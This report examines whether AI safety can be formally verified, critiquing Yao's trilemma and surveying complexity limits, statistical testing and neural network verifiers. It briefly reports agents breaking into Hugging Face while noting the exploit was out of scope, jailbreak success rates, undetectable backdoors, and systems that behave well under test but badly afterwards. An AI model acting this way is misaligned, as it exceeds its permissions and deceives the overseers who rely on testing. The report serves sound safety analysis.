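# What to do if AI safety cannot be verified: limiting systems, accepting risk, or relying on other safeguards

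## What the choice is and what verifying a system means

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Engineers in older fields check a design before anyone relies on it, and for some computer programs they can prove mathematically that the program will never do a particular forbidden thing. Nobody has such a proof for the general behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and software agents. Some theorists argue that nobody ever will, because checking gets harder as systems become more capable. If they are right, developers and governments have to decide what to do about systems whose safety they cannot establish in advance.

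Jasper Yao, a researcher with the AI Village of the DEF CON security conference, set out three answers in a preprint of June 2025, *The Alignment Trap*, and called the choice between them a "strategic trilemma". In the preprint's second version the options are:

- "Shape Capability": hold down the expressiveness of AI systems, meaning the range of input-output behaviours they can represent, so that checking them stays feasible.
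- "Accept Blind Risk": build highly capable systems in the knowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their safety.
- "Develop New Paradigms": look for kinds of safety that do not depend on checking a system's behaviour against requirements written beforehand.

Yao derives the choice from an argument about error rates. A more capable system can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer errors from it, and below some error rate checking becomes computationally infeasible. A follow-up three months later, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), restates the choice and adds that "there is no fourth option". But anyone who expects capabilities to outpace checking, for whatever reason, faces something like this choice, even if they doubt the theorems.

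### A valve that must stay shut

Much of the disagreement depends on what "checking" means, which is easier to see in a small machine than in a language model. One example is a controller on a gas line that reads the pressure from a sensor and opens or shuts a valve. It must never open the valve when the pressure is above 8 bar.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here it could require the controller to output "shut" for every sensor reading above 8 bar, which leaves nothing to judgement.

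*Verification* means establishing, by proof or by exhaustive check, that the system meets its specification on every input in a stated domain. If the sensor reports pressure as a 12-bit number, a laptop can quickly test all 4,096 possible readings. Alternatively, an engineer can find one line of code that blocks the "open" command whenever the reading exceeds 8, and show that every route to the valve passes through that line. Both methods give a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every reading in the domain, including one that a saboteur picks.

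*Testing* means running the controller on some inputs and watching what happens. A thousand bench runs show only how the controller behaved in those runs, and the engineer has to infer how it would behave in others. Testing has one advantage over the proof, which covered only the code, because a run on the real rig also exercises the sensor, the wiring and the valve.

That gap matters for *validation*, which means checking whether the specification was the right one. Suppose the sensor sticks at 5 bar while the true pressure climbs to 9. The controller opens the valve and meets its specification, because the specification covers only the sensor's readings, though people cared about the actual pressure. More verification would not have revealed this mistake in the specification.

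A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the valve, it might contain the proof about the code, calibration records for the sensor, the bench test results, a description of the spring that pushes the valve shut when the power fails, and a statement of which gas and which temperatures the argument covers. A safety case doesn't have to include a proof, but without one its strength depends on how good the other pieces are.

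Arms-control specialists use "verification" to mean checking that a state keeps to a treaty, and writers on AI policy have adopted this usage. Below, "verification" has the engineer's meaning, and "compliance checking" means checking that a developer or a state keeps to an agreed limit.

### Four obstacles that people call unverifiability

People who call advanced AI "unverifiable" may mean different things. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the word to cover two obstacles from the theory of computation. Either no algorithm can decide whether the system is safe, or one can but would take impossibly long. Two other obstacles come from outside that theory, since people may be unable to write the specification or to observe the facts that would show whether the system is safe.

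**No algorithm can decide whether every program is safe.** A valve controller might first run an arbitrary program and, if that program ever finishes, open the valve regardless of the pressure. To know whether the controller is safe, an engineer has to know whether the program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. This does not stop engineers from proving a particular controller safe, which they routinely do for simple ones.

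The limit also applies only when something is unbounded. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the question is decidable for any single, fixed, finite system, since one can in principle search through everything it could do. He argues that it becomes undecidable again when a certificate has to cover all possible finite hardware configurations, or has to establish in advance whether a system will still be safe after rewriting its own code. Every real computer has finite memory, so claims of undecidability about AI concern either idealised machines or open-ended families of machines, and readers should check which one a given claim is about.

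**Deciding it takes too long.** Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess. The game has about 10^44 positions, a finite number, so working backwards from the final positions would give a correct answer for every one, but no computer could finish the job. The valve controller would have the same problem with more sensors. Going from one 12-bit sensor to ten raises the number of possible combined readings from 4,096 to 2^120, or about 10^36. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 42 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

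Yao's central claim, that verifying a sufficiently expressive system is coNP-complete, is of this type. CoNP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose "no" answers have short, easily checked counterexamples, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them. Someone who already has a combination of readings at which the valve wrongly opens can quickly show that the valve is unsafe, but showing that no such combination exists may require checking every combination.

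But if the ten-sensor controller still contains that one blocking line, the proof is as short as before, because the engineer can use the structure of the code instead of searching. Großmann (2026), who is otherwise pessimistic about guarantees, says in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the hardness results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The difficulty also depends on the type of system. According to Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, checking a safety property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation.

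**Nobody can write the specification.** "Do not manipulate people" contains no number to check against, unlike a pressure of eight bar. Neither does "act in accordance with human values", which is how *alignment* is usually explained. Großmann identifies three difficulties. First, someone has to choose the target, and groups of people want conflicting things. Second, someone has to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. In his example, an AI system helps a drug company improve the binding of a protein, which is harmless as far as anyone knows until a pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related binding. Third, the target changes, in part because people who live with AI systems change their views about what is acceptable.

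One response to the problem of choosing a target is to align systems with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming there is a single correct set of values, but says it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. He also grants that narrow targets can be explicit, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. This concession seems to me more important than he suggests. Much of what people fear from AI systems would involve unapproved actions that can be described, and proving that a system meets a specification can be worthwhile even if the specification doesn't capture all human values.

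A limit that everyone understands can still be broken. Großmann cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and carried on.

**The relevant facts are hidden.** A stuck sensor doesn't show the true pressure in the pipe. In a subtler case, two controllers behave identically on every bench test, but one will open the valve on a certain date next year. Reading their code could reveal the difference, but a neural network's "code" consists of numbers, billions of them in a large model, and interpreting them is a research problem.

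Human intentions are also unclear. Großmann points out that they are not directly observable, and the word "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an accident, people can be tempted to pick whichever of these makes the system look at fault. He therefore wants the target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could know at the time.

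More computing power helps with only one of these four obstacles, the time it takes to decide. A computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more bits of input in the same time, too few to cover one more 12-bit sensor. A method that exploits the system's structure can do far better. Extra speed does not help at all with a truly undecidable problem. Hidden facts call for a better instrument, such as a second sensor or a way to read what is going on inside a network.

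Computing power alone may not be enough to reach agreement on a specification. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) models alignment as a task in which multiple agents, including humans, must reach approximate agreement on multiple candidate objectives with high probability. He proves that once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computational power can avoid the overhead, which comes from how much the agents have to communicate.

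### What a clean test record is worth

Where proof is out of reach, the alternative is usually statistical, and the simplest case has an exact answer. Suppose the controller fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and no trial influences the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. By convention statisticians look for the value of p at which so clean a run would have had one chance in twenty:

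(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After a thousand trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular serious complication in their own operations, for series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%.

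If a million controllers go into service and each faces one dangerous moment, a true error rate of 0.3% means 3,000 wrong openings. Under the rule, an engineer would need three billion clean trials, or 95 years at one a second, to support a rate of one in a billion, which Yao gives as the kind of tolerance that aviation and medicine require. Yao describes a "death valley" between error rates that people can verify, around 1%, and those that high-stakes uses need, below one in a million. But three million clean trials are enough to support a rate of one in a million, and that is an ordinary amount of automated testing for software. Such testing supports a much lower error rate than 1%, but only as a statistical claim about inputs like the ones tested, which is weaker than a proof.

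The rule applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and an adversary will deliberately choose different ones. Yao writes that a random input is unlikely to cause a catastrophic failure in a neural network, but someone searching for such an input can find one easily. The rule also assumes that the tester notices failures, but a test bench that logs the valve's position every ten seconds can miss an opening that lasts two. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical researchers, warns that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless, and that the result must be judged by how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients took part and for how long.

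The 95% refers to the method, not to the probability that this controller's failure rate is below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. After a thousand clean trials, two standard ones put the expected failure rate at about 0.1% and 0.05%. The paper recommends putting real knowledge into the prior. An engineer who knows about the spring on the valve has good reason to expect fewer failures than the bare count allows. There may be little comparable knowledge about a new kind of AI system.

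### Where testing belongs

A company that tests its system heavily and then releases it does not obviously fit any one of Yao's three options. The second version of *The Alignment Trap* puts it under "Accept Blind Risk", where safety is statistical and developers rely on testing and monitoring. "Develop New Paradigms" covers systems that are safe by construction because causal or structural properties constrain what they can do. In the September follow-up, Yao uses the same heading for paradigms that assume "irreducible uncontrollability" and aim to operate safely in spite of it, which sounds much less like safety by construction. Testing and monitoring still fall under accepted risk.

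Other writers separate verification from other safeguards differently. Großmann presents monitoring as an alternative to verification, with its own methods and, he finds, many weaknesses. Agarwal argues that full certificates are impossible over open-ended inputs, then asks which guarantees remain achievable. Under this division, testing is one of the safeguards that do not rely on proof.

Neither classification is quite satisfactory. Yao's puts a developer who has run three million trials in the same category as one who has run none, though "blind" describes the first developer poorly. The other classification leaves the category almost empty, because hardly anyone proposes to release a powerful system without any testing, and it lets a developer who has tested a little claim to have avoided the risk.

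In this report, testing counts as a safeguard that leaves a measurable *unverified risk*, meaning a chance of serious harm whose size is estimated from judgement or limited evidence, not proved. Whoever deploys the system accepts that risk. A firm that installs the valve controller after a thousand trials without a failure has used a safeguard and accepted a failure rate of up to 0.3%, provided the trials resembled actual use. After a million such trials, the figure is 0.0003%.

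## The formal argument that safety cannot be verified at scale

A failure rate of 0.3% might be acceptable for a valve in a small workshop, but not for a system that could black out a country. The formal case for a three-way choice starts from this difference, and Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, develops it in four steps:

1. A more capable system can do more harm.
2. The more harm an accident could do, the less often society will tolerate it.
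3. The error rate that a system must meet therefore tends to zero as capability rises.
4. The cost of checking grows exponentially with expressiveness, and expressiveness grows with capability.

If all four hold, then for any finite checking budget there is a level of capability beyond which nobody can confirm the required safety.

Yao writes in the preprint that large language models helped develop the proofs and that a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, was still in progress. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to check its steps, and several of them fail.

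### From greater capability to smaller tolerance

Yao takes the link between harm and tolerance from the F-N curve, a standard tool of risk analysis. It relates the frequency F of an accident to the number N of people it kills. In Yao's version society accepts the risk only if

F · N^α ≤ k

Here k sets the overall strictness, and α, which is at least 1, sets how fast tolerance falls as accidents get larger. Suppose a society tolerates a ten-death accident once in a thousand years. It will then tolerate a thousand-death accident once in 100,000 years if α = 1, but only once in ten million years if α = 2.

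For AI, Yao replaces N with D(C), the damage that a system of capability C could do. The acceptable probability of a catastrophe is then proportional to D(C)^−α. If damage grows without limit, this probability goes to zero. The permitted error rate also goes to zero, because Yao assumes that a higher error rate never lowers the risk.

But damage to people now alive has a limit, since there are only about eight billion of them. In the example with α = 1, the acceptable frequency for an accident that kills everyone is about 10^−12 a year. That is extremely strict but not zero, a difference that matters a great deal in step four. Counting future generations as well would make it stricter.

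Step four is weak for a separate reason, which is that Yao simply assumes that expressiveness rises with capability. Yao defines an architecture as having expressiveness m if it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of m inputs. Because expressiveness is a property of the architecture, training does not change it. A network with random weights has the same expressiveness as the chatbot that a developer trains from it, so capability can rise enormously while expressiveness stays the same.

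The paper also lists six empirical findings to support the dynamic. In one, more capable language models made more errors. In another, "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, reportedly succeeded more than 90% of the time. These findings suggest that capability alone does not make a model safe, but none of them measures how much risk people tolerate or how the effort required for checking grows.

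### A system with eight inputs

The proof that checking is hard uses a problem from logic. A tautology is a formula that comes out true whatever the values of its variables, like "it is raining or it is not raining". Take a formula with three variables, x, y and z, each of which is either true (1) or false (0):

*x and y are both true, or x is false, or y is false while z is true.*

The next step is to construct a policy, which is Yao's word for a system's rule for turning inputs into outputs. This policy takes x, y and z as inputs and gives a safe output if the formula is true and an unsafe one if it is false.

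| x | y | z | Is the formula true? | Policy's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes: x is false | Safe |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes: x is false | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes: x is false | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes: x is false | Safe |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Unsafe |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes: y is false while z is true | Safe |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes: x and y are both true | Safe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes: x and y are both true | Safe |

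The policy fails on one input out of eight, so its error rate is 12.5%. If the last part of the formula were only "or y is false", the formula would be a tautology and the policy would never fail.

The same construction works for every formula. Someone with a fast method for verifying all policies could therefore turn any formula into a policy and use the method to decide whether the formula is a tautology. This problem is the standard example of a coNP-complete problem. The truth table has eight rows for three variables and about 10^30 for 100.

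This part of the proof is correct and uses a standard technique, but Yao claims more than it proves. Yao writes in the abstract that verification "requires exponential time", which nobody has proved for any coNP-complete problem, although most computer scientists expect something close to it. Yao also claims a sharp threshold, with checking manageable until the number of variables reaches roughly the logarithm of the problem's size and coNP-complete immediately afterwards. For a problem of size 1,000, the threshold is 11 variables, where an exhaustive check takes 2,048 runs. At 12 variables it takes 4,096. The number of runs doubles with each added variable, without a larger jump at the threshold.

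### How the result depends on the tolerance

The link between the policy and the formula holds only if the tolerated error rate is below one in eight. If the engineer accepts a rate of 20%, the policy in the table and the corrected one both pass, so the engineer can no longer tell from the verdict whether the formula is a tautology. With n binary inputs, the smallest nonzero error rate is 2^−n, and the proof works only for tolerances below that.

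Yao states this condition in the theorem, but then writes that a tolerance of 10^−9 "falls squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system". The opposite is true, because 2^−n shrinks as systems get larger. At 29 inputs it is about 1.9 in a billion, just above the tolerance. At 30 it is about 0.93 in a billion, and the proof no longer applies. A tolerance of 10^−9 is therefore inside the region only for systems with at most 29 binary inputs, and a laptop can try all 537 million combinations of 29 inputs. Adding inputs that the formula ignores does not fix the argument, because only the variables the formula uses count.

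Random sampling is enough to check a system's error rate against a fixed tolerance. Under the rule of three, 3,000 random trials without an error support an error rate below 0.1%, whether the system has 12 binary inputs or 12,000. Deciding whether the true rate is 0.1000% or 0.1001% can still be extremely hard, but an engineer can avoid that question by requiring the rate to be below the tolerance by some margin.

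Sampling can estimate an error rate only if the distribution of inputs is known. Yao defines the error rate as the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely, weighted by how likely they are, but also assumes that a system is safe only if it causes no catastrophe on *any* input. Sampling can't rule out a single bad input, which is all an attacker needs. The right tolerance against an attacker is therefore zero, and at zero the hardness proof applies in full. The theorem supports a claim about unknown or hostile conditions, which is narrower than the claim that nobody can confirm the error rates engineers ordinarily use.

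At a tolerance of 10^−9, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would err about once every 11.6 days. Nobody would accept that if every error were a catastrophe, but Yao defines an error as any output that does some harm and a catastrophe as one whose harm passes a critical threshold. If one error in 10,000 passes that threshold, a catastrophe would occur about once every 317 years.

With wide deployment, however, a million copies running at that speed would produce an error every second and, at the same ratio of catastrophes to errors, a catastrophe every 2.8 hours. An error rate per decision means little unless we also know how many decisions the system makes and what share of its errors are catastrophic (aviation's 10^−9 is a rate per flight hour). Yao discusses systems with "soft errors", which can absorb some mistakes without harm, but ignores them when warning that looser standards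 would bring constant catastrophic failure.

### Are safe systems rare?

Yao has a second line of argument, which says that safe systems are so rare that developers will hardly ever find one. With n binary inputs there are 2^(2^n) possible yes-or-no behaviours. For three inputs that makes 256. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe share is 1 in 256, and at ten inputs it is about 10^−308. (Yao's definition of expressiveness counts individual inputs, not input bits, and would give only 2^m behaviours for m inputs. The paper slides from one to the other.)

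The assumption that exactly one behaviour is safe rarely holds. For example, a valve controller with three binary sensors might have to shut the valve for two of the eight sensor combinations, while the valve can safely be open or shut for the other six. Then 64 of the 256 possible behaviours, or a quarter, are safe.

Yao is right that the safe share becomes tiny in larger systems, even without this assumption. For the controller with a 12-bit sensor, if half of the 4,096 readings are above the pressure limit, the share is 2^−2048. Yet an engineer can find a safe controller in a minute, because one that always shuts the valve is safe, and so is one with the blocking line. Correct sorting programs are also a tiny share of all possible programs. Rarity would be an obstacle if developers picked behaviours at random, but nobody builds software or trains networks that way.

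According to a related theorem, the robustly safe settings of a common type of neural network have "measure zero", which means that a random draw will almost surely miss them. A line drawn on a sheet of paper also has measure zero, because it has no area and a dart thrown at random will almost surely miss it. The paper's own simulation is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because 186 of the 50,000 random linear policies Yao drew (0.372%) had a hazard probability of at most 1%.

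Yao presents the simulation as support for the theorem, so the two can be compared even though the theorem is about robustness in neural networks and the simulation is about hazard in linear policies. An appendix also extends the measure-zero claim to every positive error tolerance. This extension is false, because every policy is safe at a tolerance of 100%. The proof mistakenly treats the policies that meet a looser tolerance as a subset of those that meet a stricter one.

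The main proof has a different gap. Yao argues that every safe setting of the network's weights has an unsafe one close to it. Even if true, this would not make the safe settings a negligible share of all settings. Every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet almost all numbers are irrational. The claim is also not established, because Yao treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights, so a setting with a positive margin stays safe under any small enough change.

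According to another theorem, training will almost never lead a system into the safe set. One of its axioms is that training paths that start outside this set never enter it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Training is also directed at a target, so it can get arbitrarily close to a set that has no area, as a marble rolling in a bowl gets arbitrarily close to the lowest point.

Yao further claims that for any list of alignment techniques, even an infinite one, there is a system that none of them can align. A simple counterexample is a technique that replaces any system with one that always gives a safe default output. This would be useless in practice, but the theorem doesn't require techniques to be useful. A later theorem rules out this counterexample by considering only techniques that preserve capability. Its proof constructs a system with a backdoor hidden behind a cryptographic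 function to argue that checking is infeasible. But this system is catastrophic on about half of all inputs, so testing it on twenty random inputs would miss the problem only about one time in a million.

In the follow-up of September 2025, also a preprint, Yao makes the broader claim that any system complex enough to be useful is too complex to be safe. Much of the argument depends on the word "catastrophe", which in the mathematics means a point where a small change in the input changes the output sharply. A good valve controller has such a point at 8 bar, and that sharp change is what makes it safe. The paper's formula for the safe share of the input space is K · exp(−αC/δ^d), where C is complexity, d the number of input dimensions and δ the radius within which the output has to stay stable. The formula gives a smaller safe share as δ shrinks, but the share should grow, because a smaller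 ball around an input is less likely to touch a boundary where the output changes sharply.

### Results with firmer proofs

The weaknesses in Yao's papers do not dispose of the subject, since other people have proved related limits more carefully.

The broadest is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never opens the valve above 8 bar" is a property of this kind. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as how many states its description uses. The presence of the blocking line is a fact about the text, so an algorithm can check for it. This check won't recognise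 every safe controller, but it never has to pass an unsafe one.

Rice's theorem, like Turing's result, assumes an unbounded machine, and Agarwal observes that a deployed language model is not strictly one, because its context window is fixed and its numerical precision is finite. The relevant limit for these systems is a result about networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which Guy Katz and colleagues published at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. Each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 patterns of activity. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network can violate even a simple linear requirement, within a bounded range of inputs, is NP-complete. In NP-complete problems a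 "yes" answer, here a violating input, is easy to confirm, whereas in coNP-complete problems a "no" answer is. This result supports Yao's fourth step better than Yao's own theorem does, because it is about a kind of network that people actually use.

Hidden faults can also be deliberate. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed at FOCS 2022, a theoretical computer science conference, that under standard cryptographic assumptions a malicious trainer can backdoor certain kinds of model in a way that no efficient test will detect. This matters to anyone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust, but less to a developer who controls the training and wants the model to be easy to check.

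Complexity also affects whether a system can check its own understanding of its rules. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026), a paper for the EACL computational linguistics conference, models rules that contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible readings. Finding a combination of readings that meets all the constraints is NP-complete, and twenty such terms already allow about a million combinations. Young's three-page paper in the 2025 AIES proceedings, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, returns to the specification obstacle, using information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete.

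### Three desirable properties that conflict

Agarwal combines several of these limits in a preprint of March 2026, revised in May. It concerns three properties that people would like a verification method to have:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it never rejects an aligned one, and its certificate covers all possible inputs.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

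Agarwal argues that a verification method can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Methods that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output are sound and fast, but they leave some safe systems or some inputs uncertified. A benchmark with a pass mark is fast and can pass every safe system, along with some unsafe ones.

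Half of the argument uses the hardness results of Rice and of Katz and colleagues. The other half is that a fast method can try only finitely many inputs, so an unsafe system might behave exactly like a safe one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those values. A verifier that tests n inputs must leave a gap somewhere. Agarwal shows that if the cutoff for alignment is badly placed, the verifier will wrongly reject aligned systems across at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range of θ, which is 5% for nine inputs.

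The example works only because the verifier is so restricted. Someone who knew that the boundary was 0.05 could tell the two systems apart by asking about that one input, and someone who could look inside the system could read off θ. The second half of the argument shows a real limit on testing from the outside when the range of inputs is open-ended, but it doesn't show that a verifier with access to the code or the weights must fail.

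Agarwal also ran a small experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output was required to stay at or above 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A sound bounding method certified the requirement on up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theory. However, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have violated the requirement in part of the square, in which case certifying the whole square would have been wrong.

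### Systems that rewrite themselves

In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same three-way conflict by a different argument and extends it to systems that modify their own code. He is responding to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict advanced AI to finite systems that are certain to halt, which people could then check exhaustively. He thinks this works for one fixed system but not for everything it might turn into.

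The proof relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no general procedure can determine which logical formulas hold in every finite structure. A logical formula can describe the complete run of a program as a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other. A finite grid that fits the formula exists only if the program halts. A general procedure for determining what holds in every finite structure would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

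Gumbau Mezquita combines this with a further use of Rice's theorem to derive what he calls a dichotomy between safety and generality. An algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if what the system computes has stopped changing, and he regards such a system as narrow. He argues that supervision by a second AI does not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

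How much this argument proves depends heavily on how it defines general intelligence. If the definition includes unrestricted self-modification, then a system that developers freeze before release isn't general, however many subjects it has mastered. Developers can also avoid the need for a permanent certificate by checking each new version, or by letting the system adopt only changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts such proofs as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but many people would gladly make the sacrifice. The regress of supervisors also has a gap, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. A small, simple program can check proofs from a much more capable system.

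### When a true statement has no proof

The limits discussed so far mostly concern methods that have to handle every system. Hasan (2026) makes a claim about single decisions in an April preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. He argues that some outputs comply with a policy although no fixed verifier can certify that they do, even with unlimited computing power.

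The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million coin flips. Hasan writes the input, the output and the policy as one string x. His theorem says that for large enough n, a sound proof system can never prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n".

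Suppose the system could prove such a statement. Then a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. That program would be a short description of x, so x would not have high complexity, and the proof system would have proved something false.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The combined statement can't be proved only because its second half says that the string is complex, and Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that complexity can't be proved beyond some limit. Proving compliance alone can be trivial. For example, if a policy always allows the command "shut", a log of a million random sensor readings followed by "shut" is almost certainly very complex, yet its last word is enough to prove that it complies. Hasan's sensible recommendation that each output carry its own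 proof of compliance would be hopeless if complex outputs had no such proofs.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; in the proceedings of FORC 2026) gives a more careful result in the same tradition. It proves that no system can be accurate, trusted, and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

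The proof constructs a program, Q, that the AI system cannot assess. Q takes as input a program P and a record of the system's reasoning about P. If the record is valid and concludes that P always finishes, Q runs P on those same two inputs and returns something different from P's answer. Otherwise, Q stops immediately. If the AI system is accurate, Q always finishes, because it runs P only when P is certain to finish. But the system can never reach this conclusion about Q. If it did, Q could be run on its own code and the record of that reasoning, and it would have to return an answer different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust the system can follow this argument and know that Q always finishes, even though the system must abstain.

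This matters for plans to use a trusted AI to judge other programs, since there will always be some safe programs it cannot certify. The practical loss may be small. Failing on a single contrived program is enough for a system to fall short of "human level" as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, and they say that looser definitions could make the three goals compatible. The theorem does not show whether the system can certify the programs that people actually want to run.

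### Worst inputs and worst systems

Yao rejects the comparison between advanced AI and algorithms that are useful despite bad worst cases. Quicksort, a popular method for sorting lists, can take time proportional to the square of a list's length, but programmers use it everywhere because it is usually fast. By contrast, a capable AI system with the wrong goal will look for edge cases and exploit them, so it will run into rare failures far more often than chance would suggest, and greater capability makes it better at finding them. It might also behave well during tests and badly afterwards, or change its surroundings until they no longer resemble the tests. Good average performance also provides little reassurance if one failure could be catastrophic for everyone.

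This is a good reply to someone who relies on random testing. But it assumes that the system has a harmful goal and enough freedom to steer itself towards its own failures, and complexity theory can't show whether a given system has both.

But Yao's reply gives a reason to care about the worst-case *input*, while the hardness theorems are about the worst-case *system*. They concern the lack of any known method that is fast on every system in a large family. A developer can insist on a guarantee for every input and still choose which system in that family to build.

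The tautology problem shows how much this choice can matter. The truth table for a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 rows, and nobody knows a general method that avoids something like a search through them. But if the formula's author includes "or x is true, or x is false" among the alternatives, anyone can see that it is a tautology without checking any rows. That guarantee covers every input, including the worst, just as an exhaustive search would. The blocking line gives an equally complete guarantee for the ten-sensor valve controller, also without a search.

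A system designed for checking can therefore be easy to check, even though the problem is hard over all systems. A particular existing system may be too, since a theorem about a family does not identify which members are difficult. But unless the hard problems turn out to be easy, no fast general tool can check every finished network. This is a problem for current large language models, because developers train them to perform well and nobody has put anything like the blocking line into their weights. Anyone who wants a proof about such a model has to find helpful structure that training happened to produce, or build the system differently from the start.

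## How far verification reaches in practice

Existing software can prove properties of some trained neural networks. The choice between limiting a system, accepting its risk, and relying on other safeguards arises only where the software fails to find a proof or nobody can specify what it should prove.

### How a verifier bounds an output

Running a network on one input gives one output. A verifier starts from a whole region of inputs and computes limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in it. Suppose a small network controls the gas valve. It reads two sensors, scaled so that x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it has two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero:

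a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = a + b

The valve opens if y exceeds 2.5. The specification requires it to stay shut for every pair of readings in the range. The readings can take any value in that range, so nobody can test every pair, but a verifier can proceed as follows.

1. **Intervals.** The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for b, and y is therefore at most 4. That is true but too weak. It ignores the fact that a reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while b reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1.
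2. **Straight lines.** Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 2)/2. Putting this line in place of both units gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2. Now x₂ cancels out and the limit falls to 3, which is still too high.
3. **Splitting into cases.** If the first unit is off, y equals b and is at most 2. If it is on, the straight-line limit is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again. With the second unit off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. With both on, y = 2x₁, also at most 2.

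The output never exceeds 2 and the valve stays shut. If the valve opened at 1.8 instead, the verifier should find a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2.

Many verifiers track the region with a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a set of directions, where a point can move along each direction independently by an amount between −1 and 1. In the valve example, the output zonotope after step 2 runs from −1 to 3. This is too large, because the real network can't output a negative number. But the zonotope contains every output the network can produce, so a limit below the threshold counts as a proof.

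Verifying this network took only three cases, but larger networks can have far too many to check one by one. A practical verifier therefore needs linear bounds tight enough to settle most cases early.

### From aircraft advisories to photographs

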